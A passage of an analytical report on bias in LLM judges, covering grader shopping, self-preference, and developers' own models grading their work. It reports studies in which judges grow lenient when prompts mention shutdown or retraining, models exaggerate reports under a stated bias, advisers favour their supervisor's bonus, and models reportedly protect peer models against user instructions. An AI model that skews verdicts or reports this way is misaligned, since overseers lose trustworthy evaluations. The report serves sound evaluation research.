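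Grader shopping inflates a score most when the graders make different errors. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all three, the inflation would be 1.2 points instead of 1.7. Independent errors also make a panel's average more accurate, so the panel with the most accurate average for an honest developer also allows the most inflation by a developer that picks its favourite score. Changing the rubric or the judge's prompt until the score improves has the same effect as changing the grader.

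Credit ratings are the closest well-studied case, because companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that published ratings can be inflated even when every agency's ratings are unbiased, if issuers choose which rating to publish and investors don't allow for this. Issuers have more reason to shop for ratings when assets are more complex, because the agencies then disagree more. By analogy, published scores for essays or open-ended advice should be more prone to inflation than scores for mathematics. If the graders' errors were only 0.5 points, picking the highest of three scores would add just 0.4 points.

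*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that may inflate ratings to win business. It finds that more competition between agencies can make investors worse off by giving issuers more opportunities to shop for favorable ratings. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take ratings at face value.

This seems to contradict Collina and colleagues' conclusion that competition protects the user. The difference is largely in who chooses. Their user consults all the advisers or picks the most useful one, which rewards advisers for being informative. An issuer picks the agency that rates it highest, so agencies win business by rating generously. A developer that chooses its own grader is in the issuer's position, and it can shop around far more easily, since running another judge may cost a few dollars and take an afternoon. The developer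 could prevent this by naming the grader and the rubric before seeing any scores, or by publishing every score.

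## Do LLM judges behave like the strategic experts of the theory?

The main reason for doubt is that an LLM judge, unlike the expert in the theory, can't react to its readers. As long as a judge's prompt and weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same, nothing readers do can affect its scores. If it adds 0.5 points to answers from related candidates, it will still add 0.5 after readers start subtracting 0.5.

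A judge like this is a fixed instrument, similar to a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. Its error can also vary from score to score. If it gives 6.0, 7.2 and 8.1 to related answers that deserve 5, 6 and 7, a reader who has this list can still convert each score back. The reader loses information only when answers of different quality get the same score, for instance because scores are capped at 10.

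Scores can still be strategic if the prompt describes the consequences of a verdict and the judge responds to them, or if the developer chooses or trains the judge strategically. Suppose a developer has three judges that add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points to its models' scores, and readers subtract 0.5. The developer gains by using the third judge. If readers then subtract 0.8, it can train a judge that adds more. Each judge adds a fixed amount, but the published scores shift in response to readers, as the expert's reports do. Grader shopping is a version of this in which the graders differ only by chance.

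Experiments have tested the first way directly.

### Language models with a stated bias

*Truthful AI Advisors*, by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, put language models in the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave the model a number between 0 and 1, the bias b and both sides' payoffs, and the model sent one short message. The first four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers later added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, for a total of 39,569 messages. A statistical program acted as the receiver and learned from examples which number each message stood for.

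The table compares how much information the messages contain with the maximum the theory allows. A value of 1 means that a message reveals which twentieth of the scale the number is in, and 0 means that it reveals nothing. The measured values exclude Llama because it too often failed to follow the required format.

| Bias b | Most grades possible in theory | Information in theory | Information measured |
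|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, but much less so than the theory predicts. The models typically reported the true number plus the bias, so a number of 0.60 with a bias of 0.12 would become a message of 0.72. The receiver learned to subtract the 0.12, so the models gained nothing from exaggerating. Some information may have been lost because the models weren't perfectly consistent, which would leave the receiver unsure whether to subtract. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or stressed honesty.

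The models behaved as if the receiver would believe every message, much like the participants in Cai and Wang's experiment who named the action they wanted.

When the prompt specified how many intervals to use, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could produce the theory's coarse grades, naming a correct interval in 65% to 99% of their messages. The four original models never named a correct one. (The newer models may have memorized the formula from their training data.) But the hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 tests, because coarse grades are worse for the sender as well as the receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

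These results mostly support treating a judge as a fixed instrument, since the receiver could remove nearly all of the exaggeration by subtraction. But the receiver had learned from messages whose true numbers it knew, and readers of a developer's scores rarely have such data. The exaggeration also varied with the bias stated in the prompt, so a correction that works for one prompt may fail for another.

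### Telling the judge what a low score would cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when the prompt mentions what will happen to the candidate. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from MT-Bench and two sets of mostly harmful requests, HarmBench and WildGuard. Each response was an acceptable answer, a subtly harmful or flawed answer, a refusal, or an openly harmful answer. Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under each of four system prompts (standing instructions that come before the task), giving 18,240 verdicts.

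The baseline system prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three each added a consequence:

- models with consistently low scores would have to be retrained
- models with consistently low scores would be shut down permanently
- models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users

The effect was clearest for the subtly harmful answers to HarmBench requests. The table shows how often each judge called them unsafe at baseline, and the change in percentage points under each consequence.

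| Judge | Baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

All nine changes are towards leniency. The largest, from 33.1% to 23.3%, means that the judge flagged almost a third fewer of these answers.

The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Averaged over all four kinds of response, the share of unsafe verdicts fell by 2.7 points on HarmBench but only 0.5 points on WildGuard. Gupta, Nair and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two sets showed leniency, but that count includes comparisons with no change. In their detailed results, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. They also report average changes of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and consequence, but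 the detailed results imply −0.3 to −2.6.

Some of the leniency was correct. Qwen2.5-72B called 10% of the acceptable HarmBench answers unsafe at baseline and 7.3% with each consequence in the prompt, so it raised fewer false alarms. But on MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary questions, all three judges became stricter about refusals. DeepSeek-V3, for example, called 55% of refusals unsafe at baseline and 66% when the prompt mentioned a shutdown.

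The DeepSeek-R1 judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues searched the reasoning behind 4,560 verdicts for keywords and found no mention of the consequences. They conclude that developers can't detect the bias by reading a judge's reasoning.

This conclusion needs better evidence, because a count of zero is suspicious. The keywords included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The detailed results also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts, so some of this judge's output seems to be missing. The search may not have covered the judge's reasoning. Even a working search could miss reasoning that described the consequences in other words.

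### Goals, role-play or sensitivity to wording

A judge that becomes more lenient when a low score means shutdown may or may not be trying to protect the candidate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn against inferring human-like motives from such behaviour and list four possible causes: the model may be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, or pursuing a goal of its own.

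*Context Over Content* can't separate these causes, partly because it has no placebo. The baseline prompt was a single sentence, while the others added a passage marked as important context, and any such passage might have changed the verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a claim about the right verdict swayed judges that check the work of AI agents, even when it mentioned no consequences. Those judges were not especially lenient, since on four of five datasets a claim that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a claim that it had succeeded.

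Another problem is that a high score was good for the candidate under all three consequences, so the experiment can't distinguish a judge that favours the candidate from one that becomes lenient whenever the prompt sounds important. Gupta, Nair and colleagues expected judges to be stricter when a high score meant release to millions of users, and they call the leniency they found a paradox. It would be paradoxical if the judge cared about the public, but a judge of either other kind would be lenient in all three cases.

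Three changes to the prompt would help to tell these apart:

- Add a passage of the same length with no consequences. If the verdicts shift as much as before, the consequences are not the cause.
- Reverse the consequences, for example by telling the judge that high-scoring models will be shut down. A judge that protects the candidate should become stricter.
- Apply the consequences to a different model. A judge that protects the candidate should return to its baseline verdicts.

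*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) used similar controls in a study of business advice. Eight models advised a fictional company on how much to invest. Its chief executive would get a bonus if operating income reached a target. When income was just short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the investment budget than when the target was safe. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. The difference of 3.8 points is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.065 in a one-sided test).

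The controls strengthen the case. The models' advice didn't detectably shift in the placebo, where the purchase didn't affect operating income. With four of the models, So and Imas also changed who would get the bonus. The shift was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive, so the models responded to who would benefit, not just to the mention of a bonus. This doesn't prove that they had a goal, because a model playing a loyal subordinate would give the same advice.

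One way to test for role-play is to keep the incentive and change the role. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), models played an auditor, and a senior partner or the client's finance chief challenged their estimate without new evidence. When the challenge came with a career benefit, the models changed their estimates less and described the offer as a threat to their independence. A simple desire for reward would produce the opposite result, but auditors are supposed to behave this way. If a judge's leniency disappeared when the prompt cast it as a strict safety inspector instead of a helpful assistant, role-play would be a likely explanation.

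Researchers should also try many wordings, because a model's goal should not depend on how the prompt is phrased. Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade?*, asked small vision-language models to report the position of a red circle to a client, and told them that they would be paid most if the client ended up three units to one side of it. With the true position given as text, Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported exactly the position that paid most in 7 of 120 cases under one wording of the payment rule and in all 120 under another. The larger Qwen2.5-VL 7B did so every time under all five wordings. Testing a single wording could therefore have made the smaller model look either honest or consistently dishonest. *Context Over Content* used only one wording for each consequence.

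Even with all these controls, a model might be acting out what it thinks researchers want to see. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, could not distinguish this from scheming by examining a model's internal activity. A goal of protecting other models is plausible, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models sometimes do this against their users' instructions.

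A developer can reduce the problem without knowing its cause by leaving consequences out of the judge's prompt. The cause matters more if the judge can infer the consequences anyway, for instance from files it reads while grading. A judge that protects the candidate would then still be lenient, while one that reacts to certain phrases might be unaffected.

### A bias of unknown size

Many evaluation prompts include no information about the consequences of the scores, so the judge may well score in a fixed way rather than strategically. But readers can subtract the bonus it gives related candidates only if they know how large that bonus is.

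Take the invented judge from the start of the report, whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose the reader knows only that judges of this kind add 0.5 points to a relative's score on average, and that the bonus varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 0.3. The reader subtracts 0.5 from the measured gap between a related and an unrelated candidate. For n questions, the remaining error has two parts:

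variance of the error = 2 × 2²/n + 0.3²

The first part is noise in the two candidates' average scores, and the second is uncertainty about the bonus. The table shows the range that would contain the error about 95% of the time.

| Questions | Reader knows the exact bonus | Reader knows only the average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±1.1 | ±1.3 |
| 400 | ±0.3 | ±0.7 |
| 10,000 | ±0.06 | ±0.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±0.6 |

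Uncertainty about the bonus adds little to the error with 25 questions but accounts for nearly all of it with 10,000, at which point more questions barely help. Grading an unlimited number of questions with this judge gives no more accuracy than grading 89 with a judge whose bonus the reader knows exactly.

Differences between real judges can also be larger than the variation between repeated runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that, for one pair of models on Arena-Hard, repeating the evaluation changed the overall score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, while changing the judge changed it by up to four points. A three-point lead could therefore come from the choice of judge.

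A correction based on the bias measured on one test may also be wrong for another. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Their wrong approvals outnumbered their wrong rejections by three to one, and the bias towards approval was stronger on a harder set of tasks. A correction based on the full set would be too small for the harder set.

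When a developer compares two of its own models, the judge's bias matters less if both get the same bonus, because the bonus doesn't change which one scores higher. But the judge might give a larger bonus to the version more similar to itself, and adding questions wouldn't reveal this either.

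## What do developers do when their own models grade their models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published evaluations in which one of their own models did some or all of the grading, and both tested the grader. A developer can test a grader by having a second model grade the same answers, which is cheap but only shows whether the two models agree. Comparing the grader with human experts costs far more but comes closer to showing whether the grader is right.

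### Claude as a grader of political bias

In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of whether chatbots treat opposing political views alike. The test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair ask for help with the same topic from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A pair of answers counts as even-handed if both are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

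Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers and was also one of the six candidates.

| Candidate | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Two competitors finished ahead of both Claude models, but this is only mildly reassuring because a judge can overrate its own answers and still rank them fourth. For example, the order would be the same if Sonnet 4.5 deserved 90% and gave itself 94%.

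The Claude models did better on a second measure, how often an answer acknowledges opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which would have put it behind Grok and Llama, and corrected the figure eleven days later. On the third measure, refusals, the Claude models had low rates (3% and 5%), but Grok's was close to zero.

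Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade some of the same material. The table compares their results with Sonnet 4.5's.

| Comparison with Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on whether a pair is even-handed | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of even-handedness scores | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of opposing-views scores | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of refusal scores | 0.91 | 0.82 |

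Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.1 is a weak test for family preference, because Opus 4.1 would probably share any preference for Claude's answers. GPT-5 is a more useful check, and it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 less than Opus 4.1 did on every measure. Shared standards among Claude models could explain that gap, but so could a difference in how the grades were produced. Sonnet 4.5's grades come from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Anthropic could not obtain those probabilities for GPT-5, so it used GPT-5's written verdicts, and the two graders' thresholds for a pass don't match exactly as a result.

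The 92% agreement is also less impressive than it seems, because most pairs pass (the six candidates averaged about 90%) and graders would often agree by chance. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (81% where both pass and 1% where both fail). If GPT-5 passed about as many pairs as Sonnet 4.5, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

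The correlations are even less informative about the order of the top models, whose scores are close. If another grader gave the same six scores but reversed the order of the top four models, with Sonnet 4.5 first and Gemini fourth, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 0.99. That is because Llama 4 scores so far below the rest that it largely determines the correlation.

### Why two graders can agree and both be wrong

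Anthropic points out that human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation. This suggests that the models apply the rubric more consistently than people do, which is useful, but consistent graders can make the same mistakes.

In this invented example, two graders assess 100 pairs of answers, of which 75 are even-handed and 25 are slanted.

| True quality | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Pairs |
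|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | Pass | Pass | 75 |
| Slanted | Fail | Fail | 5 |
| Slanted | Pass | Pass | 12 |
| Slanted | Fail | Pass | 4 |
| Slanted | Pass | Fail | 4 |

The graders agree on 92 of the 100 pairs, matching the 92% agreement between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each grader misses 16 of the 25 slanted pairs, so it would rate 91% of the pairs as even-handed when only 75% are.

When two graders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so 8% disagreement means that their error rates average at least 4%. But they can also agree on a wrong answer, and the disagreement rate doesn't show how often they do. Such shared errors are a realistic worry, since Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of capable models are becoming more alike, even across developers.

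### The disagreement over Llama 4

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a test in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The even-handedness scores that Claude and GPT-5 gave differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic checked the answers by hand and found two kinds of answer pair that GPT-5 sometimes passed and Claude failed. In one, an answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree. In the other, both sides got a helpful answer, but one answer was clearly more persuasive.

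Claude's stricter reading seems closer to the test's own definition, under which a model scores low if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other. So this disagreement is not good evidence that Claude treated a competitor unfairly, but it does mean Llama 4's 66% depends a lot on the grader. The appendix explains why the graders differed but doesn't count how often each was right, which would require human verdicts on the disputed pairs.

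The gap for Llama 4 was the largest, so the two graders differed less over Claude's own answers. That only loosely limits how much Sonnet 4.5 could have favoured Claude relative to GPT-5. With 250 prompts, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about ±3 points, and only 3 points separate the top four models. A bonus of one or two points could have changed their order without showing up in the check. A more lenient grader also has little room to raise a score already at 95%.

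Changing the grader can't correct for the design of the test, either. Anthropic wrote the rubric and also trains Claude towards much the same ideal. Since early 2024 it has rewarded Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics objectively and avoiding strong partisan stances. The system prompts also differed. The Claude models were tested with the one from Anthropic's own chatbot, which includes instructions to be even-handed. Grok and Llama had their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic used public system prompts where it could and warns that these differences may affect the results. Some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 could therefore come from the set-up, and that part would remain even if GPT-5 graded the same answers with the same rubric.

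### Human experts and a cheaper substitute at OpenAI

OpenAI used human graders for the main results of GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks with outputs such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a human professional. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

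Experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, a higher share than for GPT-5 or any other model in the test. No LLM judge produced these ratings, so a judge's preference for its own text can't have affected them. The experts could still have guessed which company's model they were grading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone, since changing them would have changed the work the experts were grading.

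Experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison, so grading one model could take about 2,000 hours of their time. OpenAI therefore also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

To test it, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 is a tie, and calculated:

agreement = average of (1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|)

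In the agreement score, identical verdicts count as 1, a tie against a win counts as 0.5, and opposite verdicts count as 0. The automated grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

A gap of 5 points is larger than it sounds, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%, since it would never be more than half a point away from an expert. The automated grader scores 15.7 points above that baseline and the experts score 20.8, so the grader achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement above 50%. Weak models also inflate the average. If a model loses 85% of its comparisons with professionals and never ties, a grader that reads nothing and always prefers the professional will agree with the experts 85% of the time.

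Patwardhan and colleagues report in an appendix that the automated grader agreed with experts less when it assessed capable OpenAI models, and came closest to the level of agreement among experts when it assessed models from other developers. They link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Strong models are harder for everyone to grade, but the comparison with human agreement partly accounts for that, because the experts faced the same difficult cases.

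Lower agreement is a warning sign of family preference but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose the grader contradicts the experts in 35 of 100 comparisons involving an OpenAI model. If 30 of these errors favour the model and 5 go against it, the model's win rate is 25 points too high. If the errors split 18 to 17, the win rate is only 1 point too high, though agreement is 65% in both cases. A better measure would subtract the experts' average verdict on each candidate from the grader's, much as the DBG score does. A larger difference for OpenAI's models than for others would suggest family preference.

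OpenAI handled the weakness sensibly. It recommends human experts as the main method and doesn't consider the automated grader a full substitute. It also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks that the grader can't assess reliably, for example because they need internet access or a programming language other than Python. But the main text states only that the grader has limitations and comes within 5 points of the experts. The lower agreement on OpenAI's own models appears only in the appendix, although a developer comparing its model with one of OpenAI's would need to know about it.

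OpenAI also used GPT-5 to judge GPT-5's work in a less risky way. To try to improve the model's results, OpenAI had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts by the same model. Any general preference for GPT-5's text would apply to all four and so wouldn't affect the choice. The judge could still pick the wrong attempt if it overlooked a mistake it would have made itself.

### Anthropic's models rate Anthropic's research

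Outsiders can read the prompts used in both of those evaluations, but in September 2026 Anthropic had its models grade how much of the company's own research Claude does, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the result as one of a set of measures meant to show the public how fast AI development is moving.

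According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure, called the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. The ratings draw on internal records, including Slack messages. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was rated AL4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was rated AL3 or AL4, and none was rated AL5.

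The 26% depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. People could easily disagree about whether a scientist who checked in on Claude twice a day was directing it closely or only supervising it. If 90% of the work is at one of these two levels, then 64% is at AL3, and many of those tasks may be close to the line. If the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 and made no other errors, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%.

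A grader with a constant bias would distort the rise in the AL4 share since February less than the share itself. If it understated the share by 5 points in both months, the increase would be unaffected. But the bias may not stay constant unless the grader and the records stay comparable. A newer Claude model might grade more generously than an older one, or agents might now write longer accounts of their own work, which would give the grader more evidence of what AI did and less of what people did.

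It isn't obvious which way a bias towards Anthropic's interests would push the number, so this isn't a simple test of developer-interest bias. A high figure makes Claude look capable, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. But a high figure also supports the case for slowing AI development. A slowdown could cost Anthropic money, although its chief executive has argued for one.

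Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index with their own data and have third parties validate it.

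### What could serve as a gold judgment for the index?

The people who did the work seem the natural choice for checking the rater, because they know how much direction they gave Claude, including things they never wrote down. But staff can also misjudge how much AI helped them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an argument about research automation in Anthropic's February report. It concluded that the report's survey of model use was little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and how broad the questions were. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. If staff overestimate Claude's contribution as much as the rater does, comparing their estimates with the rater's would make the rater look accurate.

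For some questions, developers can check a model's grades against automatic logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code. A model classified the sessions, and Anthropic compared its classifications with the tool's automatic records. The two agreed over 90% of the time on whether code had changed. This is a better test than a second model's opinion, because the software records changes regardless of how any model classifies them. Logs are less useful for deciding who led a project, because they can show that Claude wrote a thousand lines but not whether the idea came from a conversation between colleagues.

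Independent evaluators with access to the company could combine both kinds of evidence. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, and have them monitor measures such as this index.

In a related investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. METR was investigating how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so it didn't directly validate the 26%. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

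According to Chan and Huamani, METR also cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. A company that trains its models on what its graders reward could see rapid progress on those tasks and much less on others.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right choice. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.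 That is an improvement because METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

### What an outsider can repeat

| Evaluation | Who graded | What outsiders have | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompts and grading instructions | The test, with any grader |
| GDPval, main results | Human experts | 220 of the 1,320 tasks | Those 220 tasks, with new experts |
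| GDPval, automated grader | A model based on GPT-5 | The same tasks and an online grading service | The grading of 208 tasks |
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's models | The scale and the overall results | Nothing, without the internal records |

The even-handedness test is the easiest to re-check, although the published checks of its grader relied mainly on other models. Anyone can run the prompts, have several graders score the answers and ask people to settle disagreements. Each run produces new answers, so a fair comparison must give every grader the same set. Otherwise, a change in the answers could look like a difference between graders.

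GDPval has the stronger evidence about its grader, because OpenAI compared the grader with experts. Outsiders can use the grading service to look for family preference, but they would have to pay for expert verdicts on the newer models they care about. They also can't change the service's instructions to find out what causes an error, as they could with a published grader.

Evaluators inside Anthropic could check the R&D Automation Index without publishing anything confidential. They could draw 300 work records at random, rate them without seeing the models' ratings, and publish only how many they placed at each level. If they placed about 26% at AL4, the margin of error would be about ±5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 26% from 19% but not from 24%.

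## Which changes to the judge or the panel reduce the bias?

A developer that wants fairer scores can change the judge's prompt, the task, the text the judge reads or the number of judges. Because a judge that chose at random would show no favouritism, a change that lowers measured bias is an improvement only if the judge still picks the better answer about as often as before.

### An instruction to ignore authorship, and a vote

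In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang studied language models that screen job applications. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 write new versions. As judges, most of the models preferred their own versions to the human originals, even after the researchers controlled for quality. On the study's measure, this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models.

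The study tested two remedies. One was a system prompt that told the model to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its content. The other was a majority vote between the model and some smaller ones that were worse at recognising their own text. The remedies cut the bias by 17% to 63% in relative terms, so a bias of 82% would fall to between 30% and 68%. The instruction adds almost no computation, and the vote adds a few calls to small models.

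But a vote can reduce bias just by adding noise. Suppose a judge picks its own answer 90% of the time, and two small models that choose at random join the vote. The majority then picks that answer only 70% of the time, so the panel appears less biased than the judge. But on other questions, where the judge alone picks the better answer 90% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 70%. The small judges therefore have to be able to do the task, and the smallest model that Roytburg and colleagues tested judged more or less at random.

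It is also unclear how much these remedies help a developer comparing two models, because Xu and colleagues measured the reductions against human writing. The bias was less consistent when models compared their own résumés with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%, while GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. An instruction can also fail, as the 2023 prompt did when it told judges to ignore the order of the answers.

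### Splitting one verdict into criteria

A judge that favors the style of an answer may rate everything about it too highly, including its accuracy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to prevent this by having the judge consider relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately.

They first measured self-preference in 20 models, using 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders:

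self-preference = how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders − baseline

The baseline comes from pairs in which other models wrote both answers. The researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders. They also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer in 100 pairs where a clear winner led by at least 2.5 points.

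| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference | Correct on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Thirteen of the 20 models were right on at least 80% of the clear cases. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8, and only three were close to neutral. LongCat was the best judge on the clear cases and also the most biased. A developer therefore can't pick a fair judge by picking an able one. (Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian judges", but nothing in the data shows intent.)

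The exact scores are less reliable. Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in an unrelated pair can be the target, so the baseline is always about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and also writes the longest ones would pick itself 100% of the time against a baseline of 50%, even if it ignored authorship. The 0.25-point threshold is also very small, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than that on about half of the individual answers. Claude's negative score could simply mean that GPT-5 and Gemini rated Claude's answers more generously than Claude did.

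Yang and colleagues then tried the five criteria on four of the biased judges, and self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that drop came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 31 points to about 9. The other three judges averaged a drop of at most about 19%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of using the criteria sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

The experiment may not have tested the procedure described in the paper, in which the judge picks a winner on each of five criteria and the majority decides. The published prompt instructs the judge to consider the five criteria, make a final decision "based on overall quality" and output a single letter, so nobody could have counted the five votes. A developer that wants a majority vote should have the judge output all five verdicts and count them in software.

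Yang and colleagues report that the judges handled clear cases about as well as before. This is reassuring about gross errors, but a developer comparing two versions of a model mostly faces close cases. The remedy needs no retraining, but it makes each judgment more expensive.

Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, in guidance from October 2026 described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Good formatting should have less effect on an evaluator that sees only the question about accuracy. With five criteria, this takes five calls instead of one. This method can still fail if the judge favours familiar text on every criterion, and Pombal and colleagues found that some judges favoured their own answers even on narrow yes-or-no questions.

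### Changing what the judge reads

The easiest change to the text is to remove the models' names, but this doesn't hide their style. Mahbub and Feng altered the style a little by swapping in synonyms, which reduced the bias slightly, but the bias grew when the judge paraphrased the competing model's answer.

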